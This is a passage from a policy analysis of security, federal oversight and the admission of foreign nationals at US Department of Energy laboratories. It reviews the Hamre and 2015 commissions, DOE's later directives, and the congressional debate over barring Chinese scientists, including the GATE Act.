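The argument has less force for some nuclear secrets. A government or terrorist group that wants its first crude bomb isn't racing the United States, so if it obtains a workable design, faster American research does nothing to offset the harm. Even old secrets can be dangerous. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, noted that Iraq's clandestine weapons programme had used documents from the Manhattan Project of the 1940s. American designers had also stopped developing new nuclear components, so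 for them "running faster" mostly meant better simulations. Hamre's reasoning fits supercomputing, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, much better than a bomb design that would still work after 50 years.

### Islands in an ocean

Hamre compared DOE's sensitive activities to a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. He wanted DOE to focus on protecting the islands, because trying to protect the whole ocean would spread its guards, investigators and money too thinly and leave the islands less safe. He warned that a "smothering blanket of regulation" would also drive creative scientists out of the laboratories.

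Blanket rules can also make people careless, because scientists who get used to ignoring pointless rules may well ignore important ones too. David Albright, a physicist who studied nuclear proliferation, told Bourge that when the government classifies too much, staff become cynical and handle the most sensitive documents the same way as ones that should never have been secret. Hamre made a similar point about procedures that are arbitrary and easy to get round.

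Graded protection means spending each extra dollar or hour of security where it removes the most risk. The commission accepted that some risk would always remain, but accepting this is politically hard. Albright said that laboratory security staff had resisted the approach for some time because they didn't want Congress to ask them why they weren't trying to stop every leak. Because officials get the blame for leaks, while hardly anyone notices the research that a rule prevented, they have a reason to prefer blanket rules even when graded ones would protect more.

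The image of a few islands fits DOE as a whole better than it fits the weapons laboratories. A quarter or more of the work there was classified, often in the same fields and under the same management as the rest. Computer networks also connected classified and unclassified work, as the Lee case had shown. The commission therefore called computer security the "Achilles' heel" of the laboratories, and it wanted stronger protection for networks as well as lighter rules for visitors.

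### Where the boundary is hard to draw

James Richardson, a former DARPA official, told Bourge that projects often combine classified and unclassified work, and that scientists want to use every technique they know. Someone who learns a method on a secret project may find it hard to keep it out of an open one. A fence around a building doesn't prevent that, so DOE has to depend on the scientist's judgement and training.

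Some unclassified information is also useful to a bomb-maker. In 1987, the three weapons laboratories approved nearly 300 requests for information from countries believed to have secret nuclear weapons programmes. The subjects included detonators, high explosives and neutron generators, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. GAO recommended that DOE seek an exemption from freedom-of-information law for such unclassified data. Aftergood gave the more everyday example of a weapons laboratory's alarm systems. Their details can't be classified because firefighters and other emergency crews need them, but nobody would want a potential attacker to have them.

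Officials created the label "sensitive but unclassified" for such cases. Hamre complained that DOE had no usable definition of it and that people disagreed about how to control the information and why it mattered. Laboratories had invented labels of their own. Export controls caused similar trouble. Laboratory staff couldn't tell which technologies counted as sensitive, so they cut back their work with foreigners to avoid breaking the law. A vague label can therefore turn graded protection back into a blanket rule, because cautious people will apply it to almost anything.

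The commission proposed abolishing the labels. Laboratories would check that they had properly classified everything that met the existing standards. DOE would then review the unclassified remainder and put anything that still needed control into a single category, "official use only". The commission wanted this middle category to be small and simple.

Much of the government did the opposite. After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies put more labels and restrictions on unclassified research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls*. Today's category, controlled unclassified information, has a basis in federal regulation that the old labels lacked, but the boundary between controlled and open research still causes confusion. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone*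 (2025) records workshop participants suggesting that agencies train their staff in when and how to impose these controls. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor 2024) reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, has proposed assessing risks project by project instead of restricting whole fields. This would make the boundary more accurate, but somebody would have to review every project.

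The hardest case is a secret that someone can work out only by combining several pieces of harmless information. Suppose one paper gives the properties of a material, another describes a computer method, and a conference talk mentions which laboratory is combining the two. None of these is secret, but together they may show what a weapons group is working on. US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts don't. This stops a laboratory from publishing the compilation, but a foreign intelligence service can still make its own.

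The National Academies' comparison with industry offers a partial answer. Companies share research on the components but guard the know-how for putting them together, which a reader of published papers would still lack. The commission's proposal for pattern analysis would also help, because counterintelligence officers who could see visitor records from every laboratory might notice that one institute was collecting the pieces, even if each visit looked innocent. But neither measure does much about papers that anyone can read, and China had learned from those too. Supporters of graded protection have to accept that some secrets will leak this way, and argue that closing the open literature would do more harm.

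The commission would have given laboratory directors much of the power to draw the boundary. Directors know the work best, but they also want good publications and happy staff, so they may be tempted to draw the islands too small. The commission tried to counter this with rigorous federal oversight, which could easily bring back the inspections and paperwork that directors already complained about.

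### What DOE adopted

DOE published the commission's report on 20 June 2002 and said that it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002). It could say this even if it had done very little. Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* noted that the accomplishments DOE listed included a trial of biometric entry controls and a working group on terrorism intelligence. Both had started the previous autumn, before the commission finished, and neither removed a rule that scientists had complained about. Later that year Witkowsky, writing as the commission's director, said in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was too early to measure results.

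In 2003, DOE proposed cutting the number of people who might face polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, and a 2006 regulation reduced the number to between 2,000 and 2,500. This is close to what the commission wanted, but the Congressional Research Service attributes the change mainly to a National Academy of Sciences study that cast doubt on whether polygraph screening works, so the commission may have had little to do with it.

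The rules on foreign visitors at first became more uniform. The Department of Energy (DOE) issued interim guidance in December 2002 and replaced the 1999 rules with a new order in 2004. Jefferson Lab was one of the seven laboratories that DOE had exempted in 1999, but its *Unclassified Foreign Visits & Assignment* told visitors that the lab now had to collect more information about nationality and visa status. A later version of the order covered all DOE facilities and included green-card holders, according to Berkeley Lab's *Foreign Visits & Assignments*.

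DOE moved closer to graded protection in 2010. *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments* (Poneman 2010) dropped the requirement for an indices check before approving visitors from sensitive countries, if they would enter only low-risk areas and see no sensitive information. At the weapons laboratories, the change covered areas open to the public but not the more protected "property protection areas". DOE also brought counterintelligence back under one headquarters office, as the commission had recommended. But in its security order of August 2026, DOE still listed replacing blanket rules as an aim.

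## The 2015 laboratory commission and the burden of federal oversight

The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories complained in its October 2015 report that federal control wasted the DOE laboratories' time and money. It meant control of every kind, including budgets, hiring, fire codes and security. People who argue that security drives scientists away from the laboratories often cite the commission, but none of its 36 recommendations was to loosen the rules on clearances, polygraphs or foreign visitors.

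Congress ordered the review in a spending act for fiscal year 2014, asking whether the 17 laboratories duplicated one another's work, how efficiently they ran, and how DOE's oversight affected them. The nine commissioners visited every laboratory, heard 85 witnesses and interviewed staff at more than 100 offices. TJ Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy, and Jared Cohon, a former president of Carnegie Mellon University, co-chaired the commission.

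### Lost trust and detailed control

Glauthier and colleagues found that DOE and many of its laboratories no longer trusted each other, and they blamed both sides. Laboratories kept some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies secret, told DOE about problems late, and quietly started work in new fields to claim them before other laboratories could. DOE doubted that the laboratories were keeping it fully informed about money, technical progress, safety and security, so it controlled their work in increasing detail.

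For fiscal year 2014, Congress divided the weapons budget into 70 programme lines. By the time the money reached the sites, DOE had split it into 1,278 pots, or 2,369 including money from earlier years. Many decisions also needed several layers of approval, and the commissioners repeated a saying that almost anyone in the chain could say no, but only the person at the top could say yes.

DOE often responded to a failure at one site with new rules for all of them. In their second volume, Glauthier and colleagues found that the number of DOE directives binding contractors rose steadily after 1995, and faster in the 2000s, before reforms slowed the growth around 2010. They attributed the rise in safety and security directives to public criticism of the laboratories' record. The commission wanted penalties to match the seriousness of a failure and to fall only on the laboratory responsible.

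Many of the commission's examples had nothing to do with secrets. One contract clause required vending machines that accepted and dispensed $1 coins. A DOE safety regulation still cited the 2005 edition of the national electrical code, which had been updated three times since 2006, so a laboratory whose electricians followed the current code was technically in breach. In the first half of 2015, the NNSA proposed replacing a personnel order in Sandia's contract with two new clauses. Sandia's staff spent about 150 hours reviewing the proposal before the NNSA dropped it. DOE was supposed to review each order every four years, but 60 of the 87 orders with requirements for contractors were overdue, some dating back to 1992.

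These examples show that the burden was real, but the commission had no estimate of how much research was lost as a result. It admitted that it had only anecdotal evidence that DOE's rules made buildings more expensive. Some people also valued the rules. Officials at Lawrence Berkeley said that the University of California, which runs the laboratory, had chosen to follow some of DOE's safety requirements when constructing its own campus buildings.

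### What the commission said about security

The commission first presents security failures as a cause of the lost trust. Glauthier and colleagues wrote that several high-profile failures in security, safety, project management and operations had led Congress to tighten its budget controls and order more studies. On this account, security lapses helped bring about the heavy oversight of all kinds of work.

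The weapons laboratories had more rules than most. In 2015, Los Alamos had 97 DOE directives in its contract, Sandia had 85 and Lawrence Livermore had 84, according to Glauthier and colleagues. SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, had 41. But Brookhaven, an open-science laboratory, also had 85, and Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, had 88. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain the differences. The commission thought laboratories with riskier operations of any kind tended to have more directives.

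Outside inspections and audits were also a bigger problem at the weapons laboratories. At Livermore, the local DOE office made more than 1,000 walk-through checks a year in addition to its formal assessments. The commission counted assessments of all operational subjects together, and one of the main DOE offices responsible for them inspects both safety and security. The commission's count shows that weapons scientists worked under closer scrutiny, but not how much of it was about security.

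The commission's overhead figures have the same limitation. For every dollar of direct costs, the weapons laboratories spent 85 cents on indirect costs, compared with 58 cents at the other laboratories and 57 cents at leading research universities. The weapons laboratories' figure included guards and other security costs, which account for some of the 27-cent gap with the other laboratories, but the commission didn't say how much. It found the gap understandable because the weapons laboratories also had extra health costs and old nuclear facilities to clean up.

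Glauthier and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to judge the quality of research. The Office of Science asks outside experts to review its laboratories' work, and the commission wanted other parts of DOE to adapt the practice. But it accepted that classification limits such reviews at the weapons laboratories. This was one reason it opposed merging the nuclear design work of Los Alamos and Livermore, since only those two laboratories have the cleared experts, computer codes and experiments to check each other's designs.

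### Clearances and the money to wait for them

The commission linked security to talent most directly in a single sentence about clearances, in a discussion of research funding. It wrote that the weapons laboratories often have to hire people before their clearances arrive, and that the process "can take up to a year or longer". Until new employees are cleared, the laboratory has to find money for their unclassified work.

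Much of that money comes from laboratory directed research and development, a fund that each laboratory raises by adding a charge to its other research. It is the only research money at the director's discretion. Scientists propose projects, which compete for selection by the laboratory. The fund paid for more than half of the postdoctoral researchers at each weapons laboratory, and many of them later joined the permanent staff. The figures below, from Glauthier and colleagues, cover fiscal years 2008 to 2012, except for Livermore's, which cover 2010 to 2013.

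| | Sandia | Lawrence Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postdocs whom the fund supported | 56% | 51% | 59% |
| Share of those postdocs who became full-time staff | 77% | 74% | 49% |

The table shows how much the weapons laboratories depended on discretionary money to recruit scientists. It doesn't show how many of these postdocs were waiting for a clearance, or how many gave up and left. The fund supported postdocs for other reasons too, such as trying out new ideas, and security may not be why Los Alamos kept fewer of them.

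Congress had meanwhile been cutting the fund. Before fiscal year 2006, a laboratory could spend up to 6 per cent of its research budget on these projects, and the projects paid no overhead. Congress then raised the cap to 8 per cent but made the projects pay overhead. In 2014 it lowered the cap back to 6 per cent and kept the overhead charge.

The commission calculated the effect for a laboratory with an overhead rate of 80 per cent. Under the old rule, $1 million of research budget allowed $60,000 of discretionary research. Under the 8 per cent cap, the laboratory could set aside $80,000, but only about $45,000 of that paid for research after overhead ($80,000 divided by 1.8). Under the 6 per cent cap, the amount left for research fell to about $33,000. The laboratory would need a cap of roughly 10 per cent to return to its original level of discretionary research.

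The commission asked Congress to restore funding to its old level. This would have given new staff better-funded work while they waited for clearances, but it would not have shortened the wait.

### The limits on conference travel

At every laboratory the commission visited, staff complained that new rules were keeping them away from scientific conferences. Approval took so long that many scientists no longer submitted papers, for fear they wouldn't be allowed to go and present them. The commission thought this cut researchers off from the latest work in their fields and would make it harder to attract and keep good staff.

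The complaint resembles the objections to security rules in 1999, but these limits on travel and conferences came from an effort to save money. In 2010, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, caused a scandal with its spending on a conference. A presidential order on efficient spending followed in November 2011, and the White House budget office issued detailed limits on both travel and conferences in 2012. DOE responded by requiring several layers of approval. According to Glauthier and colleagues, it set these out in a memorandum rather than a numbered order, so a count of directives would not include them.

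DOE gave the laboratories more freedom over conferences in August 2015, two months before the commission finished. The commission welcomed the change but wanted the whole government to reconsider its limits on conferences.

### Recommendations 7 and 8

Recommendation 7 would let laboratories follow ordinary federal, state and national standards instead of DOE's own for work that is unclassified, non-nuclear and not highly hazardous. For example, a laboratory could build an office block to current building codes and follow the same employment law as other employers. The commission also wanted DOE to cut back its approval processes. But it considered DOE's own requirements "appropriate" for nuclear, high-hazard or classified activities, so the recommendation would leave the security rules for classified work in place.

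The change could still have affected much of the laboratory system. Three laboratories, including Ames and Fermilab, had only non-hazardous facilities, according to Glauthier and colleagues. At the other 14, between 3 and 25 per cent of facilities were nuclear or radiological. Many of the remaining buildings might have qualified if they had no other serious hazards and housed no classified work.

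Recommendation 7's effect on unclassified but sensitive work is less clear. Export controls are federal regulations, so they would have continued to apply. DOE's order on foreign visitors is the department's own rule and covers unclassified research, so the recommendation, read literally, might have replaced it with whatever federal standard existed. The commission probably didn't intend this, since its examples of low-risk areas were personnel, business services and other administration, and it discussed construction separately.

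In Recommendation 8, the commission asked DOE to consult more experts before issuing new rules, especially experts from the laboratories and local offices, about what each rule would achieve and cost. DOE would then match the rule's strictness to the risk. This applies the reasoning behind graded protection to all requirements, including those on safety and finance. At the time, laboratories usually assessed a directive's effects only after DOE had approved it, when it was hard to change.

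DOE's rules already allowed some flexibility, but Glauthier and colleagues found that laboratories benefited from it unevenly. To use it, a laboratory needed a good relationship with its local DOE office and someone willing to take responsibility for the risk. Sandia had permission to follow an international quality management standard instead of DOE's order. Many laboratories met a similar standard for environmental management, but most had either never asked to use it in place of DOE's requirement or had been turned down. A risk-based rule will therefore work much like a blanket rule unless officials are willing to use it.

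The commission's best evidence that more rules don't always bring more protection comes from data on accidents. DOE added many safety requirements in the early 2000s, but Glauthier and colleagues found no significant fall in safety incidents as a result. They compared incidents at the weapons laboratories with those at a weapons components plant in Kansas City and in American manufacturing and construction between 2002 and 2013. The finding is weaker evidence about security, because laboratories know about most serious injuries but may never discover that a spy has copied a file.

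### Reviews of the weapons laboratories, 2012 to 2014

A National Academies committee had already made similar complaints about the weapons laboratories in *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012). It found that trust between the NNSA and the laboratories had broken down, and warned that detailed federal control of laboratory operations put research quality at risk. The committee traced part of the distrust to earlier failures in safety, security and business practices at Los Alamos.

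A second National Academies review, *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), assessed the research itself. It found the science and engineering healthy and vibrant, and Glauthier and colleagues agreed. These findings count against the claim that oversight or security had already ruined the laboratories' science. Damage may take years to appear, as experienced staff retire and fewer good recruits replace them, but neither the 2013 review nor the 2015 commission showed that this had begun.

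The Augustine-Mies panel, which Congress created in January 2013, went further in criticising the management. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. In *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), the panel concluded that the NNSA had failed to become the effective, mission-focused organisation that Congress had wanted. It recommended returning the weapons programme to the energy secretary's direct leadership, a position close to Bill Richardson's in 1999, but Congress kept the NNSA.

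The panel also criticised DOE for basing part of each contractor's fee on a performance score. It thought this encouraged officials to check small tasks rather than overall results. The panel wanted a simpler budget with fewer internal controls. The 2015 commission adopted these points and extended some of them to the other laboratories. Augustine served on both groups, so their agreement is not fully independent.

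### Whether troubled laboratories need more control

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, replied to the commission that troubled laboratories need more federal control. The group had already argued in *Energy Labs Feel the Heat as Their Effectiveness Is Examined* that there was redundancy among the 17 laboratories and that merging some of them would reduce waste. The commission, however, concluded that most of the overlap was deliberate and useful, especially when several teams were trying different approaches to a new problem.

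The commission's own findings partly support the watchdog on control. If laboratories hide problems from DOE, officials have good reason to inspect them closely. The commission wanted local DOE offices to rely more on each laboratory's contractor assurance system, which the laboratory uses to monitor its own performance and report to DOE. Some local offices had already cut their staff by half as these systems took over part of the work. But the NNSA worried that the systems at the weapons laboratories weren't yet reliable enough to replace its inspections. GAO also found in 2015 that the NNSA had no complete policy for using the information from these systems.

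The commission proposed giving more freedom only to laboratories that earned DOE's trust and keeping the others under heavier control. For a negligent laboratory, it suggested withholding some of the laboratory's powers or tying its funding to more frequent milestones. The commission and the watchdog largely agreed on that point, but they differed more over how DOE should treat laboratories that hadn't failed and how far DOE could rely on a laboratory's account of itself.

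Another of the commission's proposals would have removed a penalty for poor security. The Rudman panel had wanted contractors to lose fees if they failed to meet security standards. Glauthier and colleagues recommended a fixed fee instead, because they thought incentive fees encouraged box-ticking and made contractors look interested only in profit. The contractor at Los Alamos could earn up to $63.4 million in fees, about 3.2 per cent of the laboratory's DOE budget, while the average across the laboratories was less than 1.8 per cent. The commission pointed to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where staff said that a fixed fee had reduced bureaucracy. But that laboratory doesn't design nuclear weapons, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a contractor would guard weapons secrets as carefully if its fee didn't depend on doing so.

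### DOE's response and the directives of August 2026

DOE published its formal response in February 2016. According to SSTI's *DOE Issues Formal Response to CRENEL Report*, the department committed to several objectives, including identifying and providing the resources the laboratories needed. The commission had praised Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz for improving relations with the laboratories but feared the progress would not outlast his term. It noted that more than 50 earlier reviews had made similar criticisms without producing comprehensive change, and wanted a standing body to track what happened to its advice. Transition papers from the Department of Energy (2017) included summaries of the commission's report and the Augustine-Mies report, along with DOE's response.

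More than ten years later, DOE was still trying to reduce the same burden. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (Department of Energy, 13 August 2026) announced revised directives for the day-to-day running of the department's laboratories, plants and sites, but didn't name the directives that had changed. The department said it was updating "outdated and duplicative operating requirements" to give scientists more time for research, and it cited more than three decades of outside recommendations. It promised to maintain rigorous safety and security standards.

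On 5 August, eight days before it announced the package, DOE issued O 470.7, its umbrella order for security, and cancelled its order on controlled unclassified information. It didn't say whether these changes were part of the package. The new security order partly follows the commission's advice. It bases protection on risk, but federal officials keep the final say. DOE left its order on clearances unchanged.

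## Whether to exclude scientists by nationality

The Rudman panel and Hamre's commission both wanted foreign scientists to keep working at DOE laboratories, with better checks. Many Republicans in Congress now want to bar most citizens of China, Russia and a few other countries, even from unclassified research. DOE decides case by case, with stricter checks for people from those countries. Defenders of that approach fear that a ban would deprive American science of people it needs.

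### What the law already forbids

Congress has already banned most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the weapons laboratories, except for areas open to the public. The ban was part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 and took effect on 15 April 2025. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* also applies it to nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. US citizens, US permanent residents and international nuclear inspectors are exempt.

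The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual but must certify to Congress, at least 30 days before the person enters, that admitting them serves national security and that they will see nothing classified. The secretary must also certify that DOE has consulted other agencies about the risk and that the background check found no undisclosed ties to a covered country's military or intelligence services.

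The ban applies only to facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the NNSA's work. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that DOE could partition sites such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser used for both weapons research and basic science.

The Biden White House objected to an early version of the ban in June 2024, arguing that DOE already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). But in February 2025 Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science under Biden, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the laboratories' directors had accepted the ban and were ready to apply it (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

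In December 2025 Congress moved the ban to a different part of the code. The text exempts international inspectors from the four countries, though The Washington Times (2025) reported the ban as a new restriction that would keep them out too.

### The GATE Act

The remaining dispute is mainly about the other 14 laboratories. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a ban at all 17, with waivers. Senator Mike Lee of Utah told the February 2025 hearing that opposition from the Energy Committee's previous chairman had kept the ban out of the defence act. Ambrose reported that Congress instead updated DOE's screening of foreign visitors across all the laboratories.

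Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a new version in March 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would bar DOE laboratories from admitting nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba without a waiver. The bill covers both visitors and people who stay for more than 30 days. It also covers access to a laboratory's information and technology, so it would stop remote users. Existing approvals would end when the bill became law.

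The bill exempts permanent residents. Unlike DOE's order, it doesn't take country of birth into account, so it probably wouldn't affect Chinese-born citizens of other countries.

To grant a waiver, the energy secretary would have to consult DOE's intelligence director and a senior FBI counterintelligence official. The secretary would then certify that the benefits of admitting the person outweighed the risks, and notify six congressional committees within 30 days. This is looser than the rule at the weapons laboratories, where the secretary has to notify Congress in advance.

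The bill had six Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones in October 2025, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act* (2025). In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), Sen. Mike Lee's office blamed Democrats on the Energy Committee for blocking the bill. Lee chairs that committee, and Republicans held 11 of its 20 seats in 2025, so Democratic opposition may not be the only obstacle.

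Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a House version on 13 August 2026. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) predicted broad bipartisan support. In early September the bill still had one sponsor and had not left the House Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *GATE Act of 2026* (2026).

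### Counting Chinese nationals at the laboratories

Republican senators published most of the recent figures in two letters to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and nine colleagues signed the first in January 2026 (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). Cotton and Lee signed the second in June, and Lee's office published it with DOE's figures for fiscal year 2025 (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026).

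| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Chinese nationals |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People approved for access to laboratory sites, information or technology | about 3,200 |
| 2025 | Short-term visits | about 1,900 |
| 2025 | Long-term research assignments | about 1,300 |
| 2025 | Formal employment | about 2,100 |
| 2025 | Access to user facilities, on site or remote | more than 5,000 times |

The 2025 figures add up to more than 10,000, but that total may count some people more than once. A scientist might visit in the autumn and begin an assignment in the spring, and the last figure counts every occasion of access.

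Comparing the two years is also risky. The 2024 figure leaves out permanent residents, but the senators didn't say whether the 2025 figures do. Visits and assignments in 2025 add up to about 3,200, the same as the 2024 total, so the 2024 figure may have left out employees too. If it did, the figures show no sign of growth.

In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Intelligence Committee published *Containment Breach*, which reported that nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals worked in person at the laboratories as contractors. Contractors employ almost all laboratory scientists, so these are probably ordinary staff. The figure roughly matches the senators' 2,100.

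The larger figures often cited in this debate measure other things. In fiscal year 2023, DOE gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to the laboratories, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia combined. Senator Joni Ernst's office counted 28,028 Chinese nationals who visited over three years, but the Washington Free Beacon described the same data both as trips and as people.

None of these totals shows how sensitive the work was. A physicist who studies neutrinos at Fermilab counts the same as one who works on advanced batteries. In their June letter, Cotton and Lee had to ask DOE whether any Chinese nationals could use export-controlled technology and, if so, how many.

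### The duty to help Chinese intelligence

The case for a ban begins with Chinese law. Cotton and Lee wrote in June that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. In January the senators claimed more broadly that the regime can compel scientists "in one way or another" to hand over what they learned.

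This duty matters only if China can enforce it. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed at the 2025 hearing that the pressure on Chinese nationals at the laboratories could be immense. Senator James Risch said the authorities do "bad things" to the families of people who give up China for American citizenship. A scientist with parents in Shanghai or plans to return there has more to fear than one with neither. In their two letters, the senators cited no case in which officials had used the law against laboratory staff.

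The argument also applies to people the GATE Act would not cover. A permanent resident from China is still a Chinese citizen with the same legal duty, and a naturalised American may have relatives in China. Cotton told the hearing that he wasn't talking about either group. But in January he and his colleagues treated the permanent residents left out of their count as a further concern.

The exemption makes sense if people who settle in the United States are less likely to give in to pressure. But that is a judgement about a person's ties, which vetting tries to assess.

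### Why supporters of a ban distrust vetting

The senators argued in January that so many Chinese nationals come to the laboratories that DOE's counterintelligence office can't vet them all properly. They gave no figures for the office's staff, backlog or mistakes. If the number of people to vet were the only problem, DOE could hire more investigators or admit fewer people.

They also argued that China hides its scientists' links to the Communist Party, so a background check will probably miss them. The House Select Committee on China found weaknesses at DOE that would make such links harder to spot. DOE's research security office, which opened only in 2023, had too few analysts who could read Chinese. The office couldn't see all of the department's own grant data, and DOE didn't check on research partnerships after awarding the money. But much of this evidence concerns grants to universities,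 and the committee also found that DOE vets university researchers and laboratory staff through separate systems. DOE could also fix most of the weaknesses.

Better evidence about the laboratories may be classified. The House committee says a federally funded research centre interviewed laboratory scientists, surveyed sites and reported serious failures, some involving DOE's intelligence office, and that the head of that office then classified the report. Paul Dabbar, under secretary for science in Trump's first term, mentioned a classified report by the research organisation MITRE on how laboratories and counterintelligence officers coordinate. This may be the same report.

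Dabbar told the 2025 hearing that while he was in office, DOE found many people at the laboratories who were also working for China. At one laboratory, this included joint nuclear weapons work. In another case, a Chinese national used a job at a DOE laboratory to get into an important quantum project at a different federal agency. Dabbar supported a ban with waivers, but he said counterintelligence officers at the laboratories generally did their work quite well, and that the biggest problem was who had the power to approve a visit or a hire. He also wanted under secretaries to approve every such case themselves, which DOE could require without a ban.

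Cotton also complained that laboratory directors usually come from science and sometimes compete for talent, and he believed that a person whom one laboratory refused could apply to another. A refusal that applied at every laboratory would prevent people from doing this.

The senators' best point is that vetting can't find ties that form later. An honest researcher with a clean record may come under pressure only after she goes home. A ban would deal with this risk, but so would keeping her away from work that China's military could use.

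The GATE Act itself would rely on vetting, because the secretary couldn't judge the risk of a waiver without a background check. If DOE wanted to keep all 2,100 Chinese employees and none were permanent residents, the secretary would have to certify about eight people every working day for a year. In practice, the secretary would either sign off on other officials' decisions or grant very few waivers.

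### What people learn from unclassified work

Some DOE officials told the House committee that research should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled. The committee replied that a job at a laboratory provides much more than a published paper does. Staff work beside leading experts, use rare instruments and supercomputers, and see unpublished data. Puglisi made a similar point at the hearing, saying that China often takes practical know-how, including knowledge of what didn't work. This is a convincing account of how skill spreads, and it means that laboratories can lose valuable knowledge even when their secrets are protected.

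The committee's main example is the "Los Alamos Club", Chinese media's name for scientists who had returned to China from Los Alamos to do military research. A later analysis identified more than 160 former Los Alamos scientists who had gone back to China, 59 of whom had joined its Thousand Talents recruitment programme. One member of the club, Chen Shiyi, ran a turbulence laboratory at Peking University and was central to developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle.

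It is hard to tell from these careers how much the scientists learned at Los Alamos rather than elsewhere. Not all of them did military work after they returned. The existing ban has covered Los Alamos since April 2025, so its former staff are better evidence for that law than for closing Argonne or Fermilab to Chinese scientists.

The committee also counted about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged DOE support and involved Chinese institutions. Roughly half had partners in what the committee called China's defence research and industrial base. That category includes universities with military ties as well as weapons laboratories, so the count doesn't show how many papers were useful for weapons. Because scientists can write papers together by email, a ban on entering the laboratories might prevent few of these partnerships.

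One of the committee's case studies concerned a professor at Stanford and SLAC who also held a post at a subsidiary of China's main nuclear weapons research complex. A rule against such second jobs would cover the professor regardless of nationality. Dabbar said that before his changes, DOE policy allowed laboratory researchers to work for China while working at the labs.

### The case for admitting Chinese scientists

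DOE did not immediately answer questions about the House report, according to Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press. The committee said DOE executives had defended the presence of Chinese researchers by arguing that visitors would see how advanced the laboratories were, then go home and persuade their colleagues to give up trying to beat the United States. The committee was right to call this strategy naive. But it was paraphrasing an argument it opposed, and Richmond made a better case in public.

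She argued that American science depends on people from abroad. About 60 per cent of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. This figure covers people from every country and includes naturalised citizens, whom nobody proposes to ban, so it doesn't show what the laboratories would lose without Chinese nationals. The House committee answered that the laboratories could recruit from a vast pool of scientists elsewhere. It didn't estimate how many of the nearly 2,000 Chinese staff they could replace, or how well.

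Richmond gave more useful figures on who stays. Among Chinese citizens who graduated in the United States, she said, 88 per cent were still there after five years and 81 per cent after ten. If laboratory staff behave similarly, most of the skill they acquire would stay in the country. But 190 of every thousand would have left within ten years, and a few of those could matter a great deal to a weapons programme.

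The exemption for permanent residents would save less of this talent than it seems to. Foreign scientists often spend years on temporary visas before they become permanent residents. The GATE Act would keep Chinese scientists out of the laboratories during those years, when many of them are choosing where to build a career.

Richmond said that laboratory leaders and counterintelligence officers vetted each person by looking at their background, project, partners and access to the site. If they disagreed, the case went to her, and she said that no concerning cases had reached her. That may be because the two sides settled the hard cases sensibly, or because too many decisions were being made at a low level, as Dabbar believed.

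Richmond also worried that restrictions would spread to research that scientists will publish anyway. Risch said the United States should never have shared its open science with China, which had used it to catch up, but conceded that "that ship has sailed." Cotton objected that China admits hardly any Americans to its equivalent laboratories. His complaint about reciprocity is fair, but a one-sided exchange can still bring in researchers the United States wants.

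Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked about the opportunity cost of turning away people who could help American technology. Richmond said many Chinese citizens had contributed at the laboratories, and offered to send the committee examples. Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a scientist who had lost his US clearance and gone on to help China start its missile programme. He evidently meant Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer at Caltech whom the United States deported in 1955. Qian's case shows how badly exclusion can go wrong, but most people a ban would affect are not engineers of his exceptional ability.

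### Exclusion by affiliation

Puglisi warned the hearing against both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors". She wanted a national centre that would collect open-source information about foreign institutions and share it with American ones. She also proposed a faster process for visiting researchers who agreed to follow clear standards of conduct.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has also tried to exclude people based on their institutions and funding. His SAFE Research Act would deny federal science money to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk. The House passed it, but Congress left it out of the defence act in December 2025, according to Klepper and Tang.

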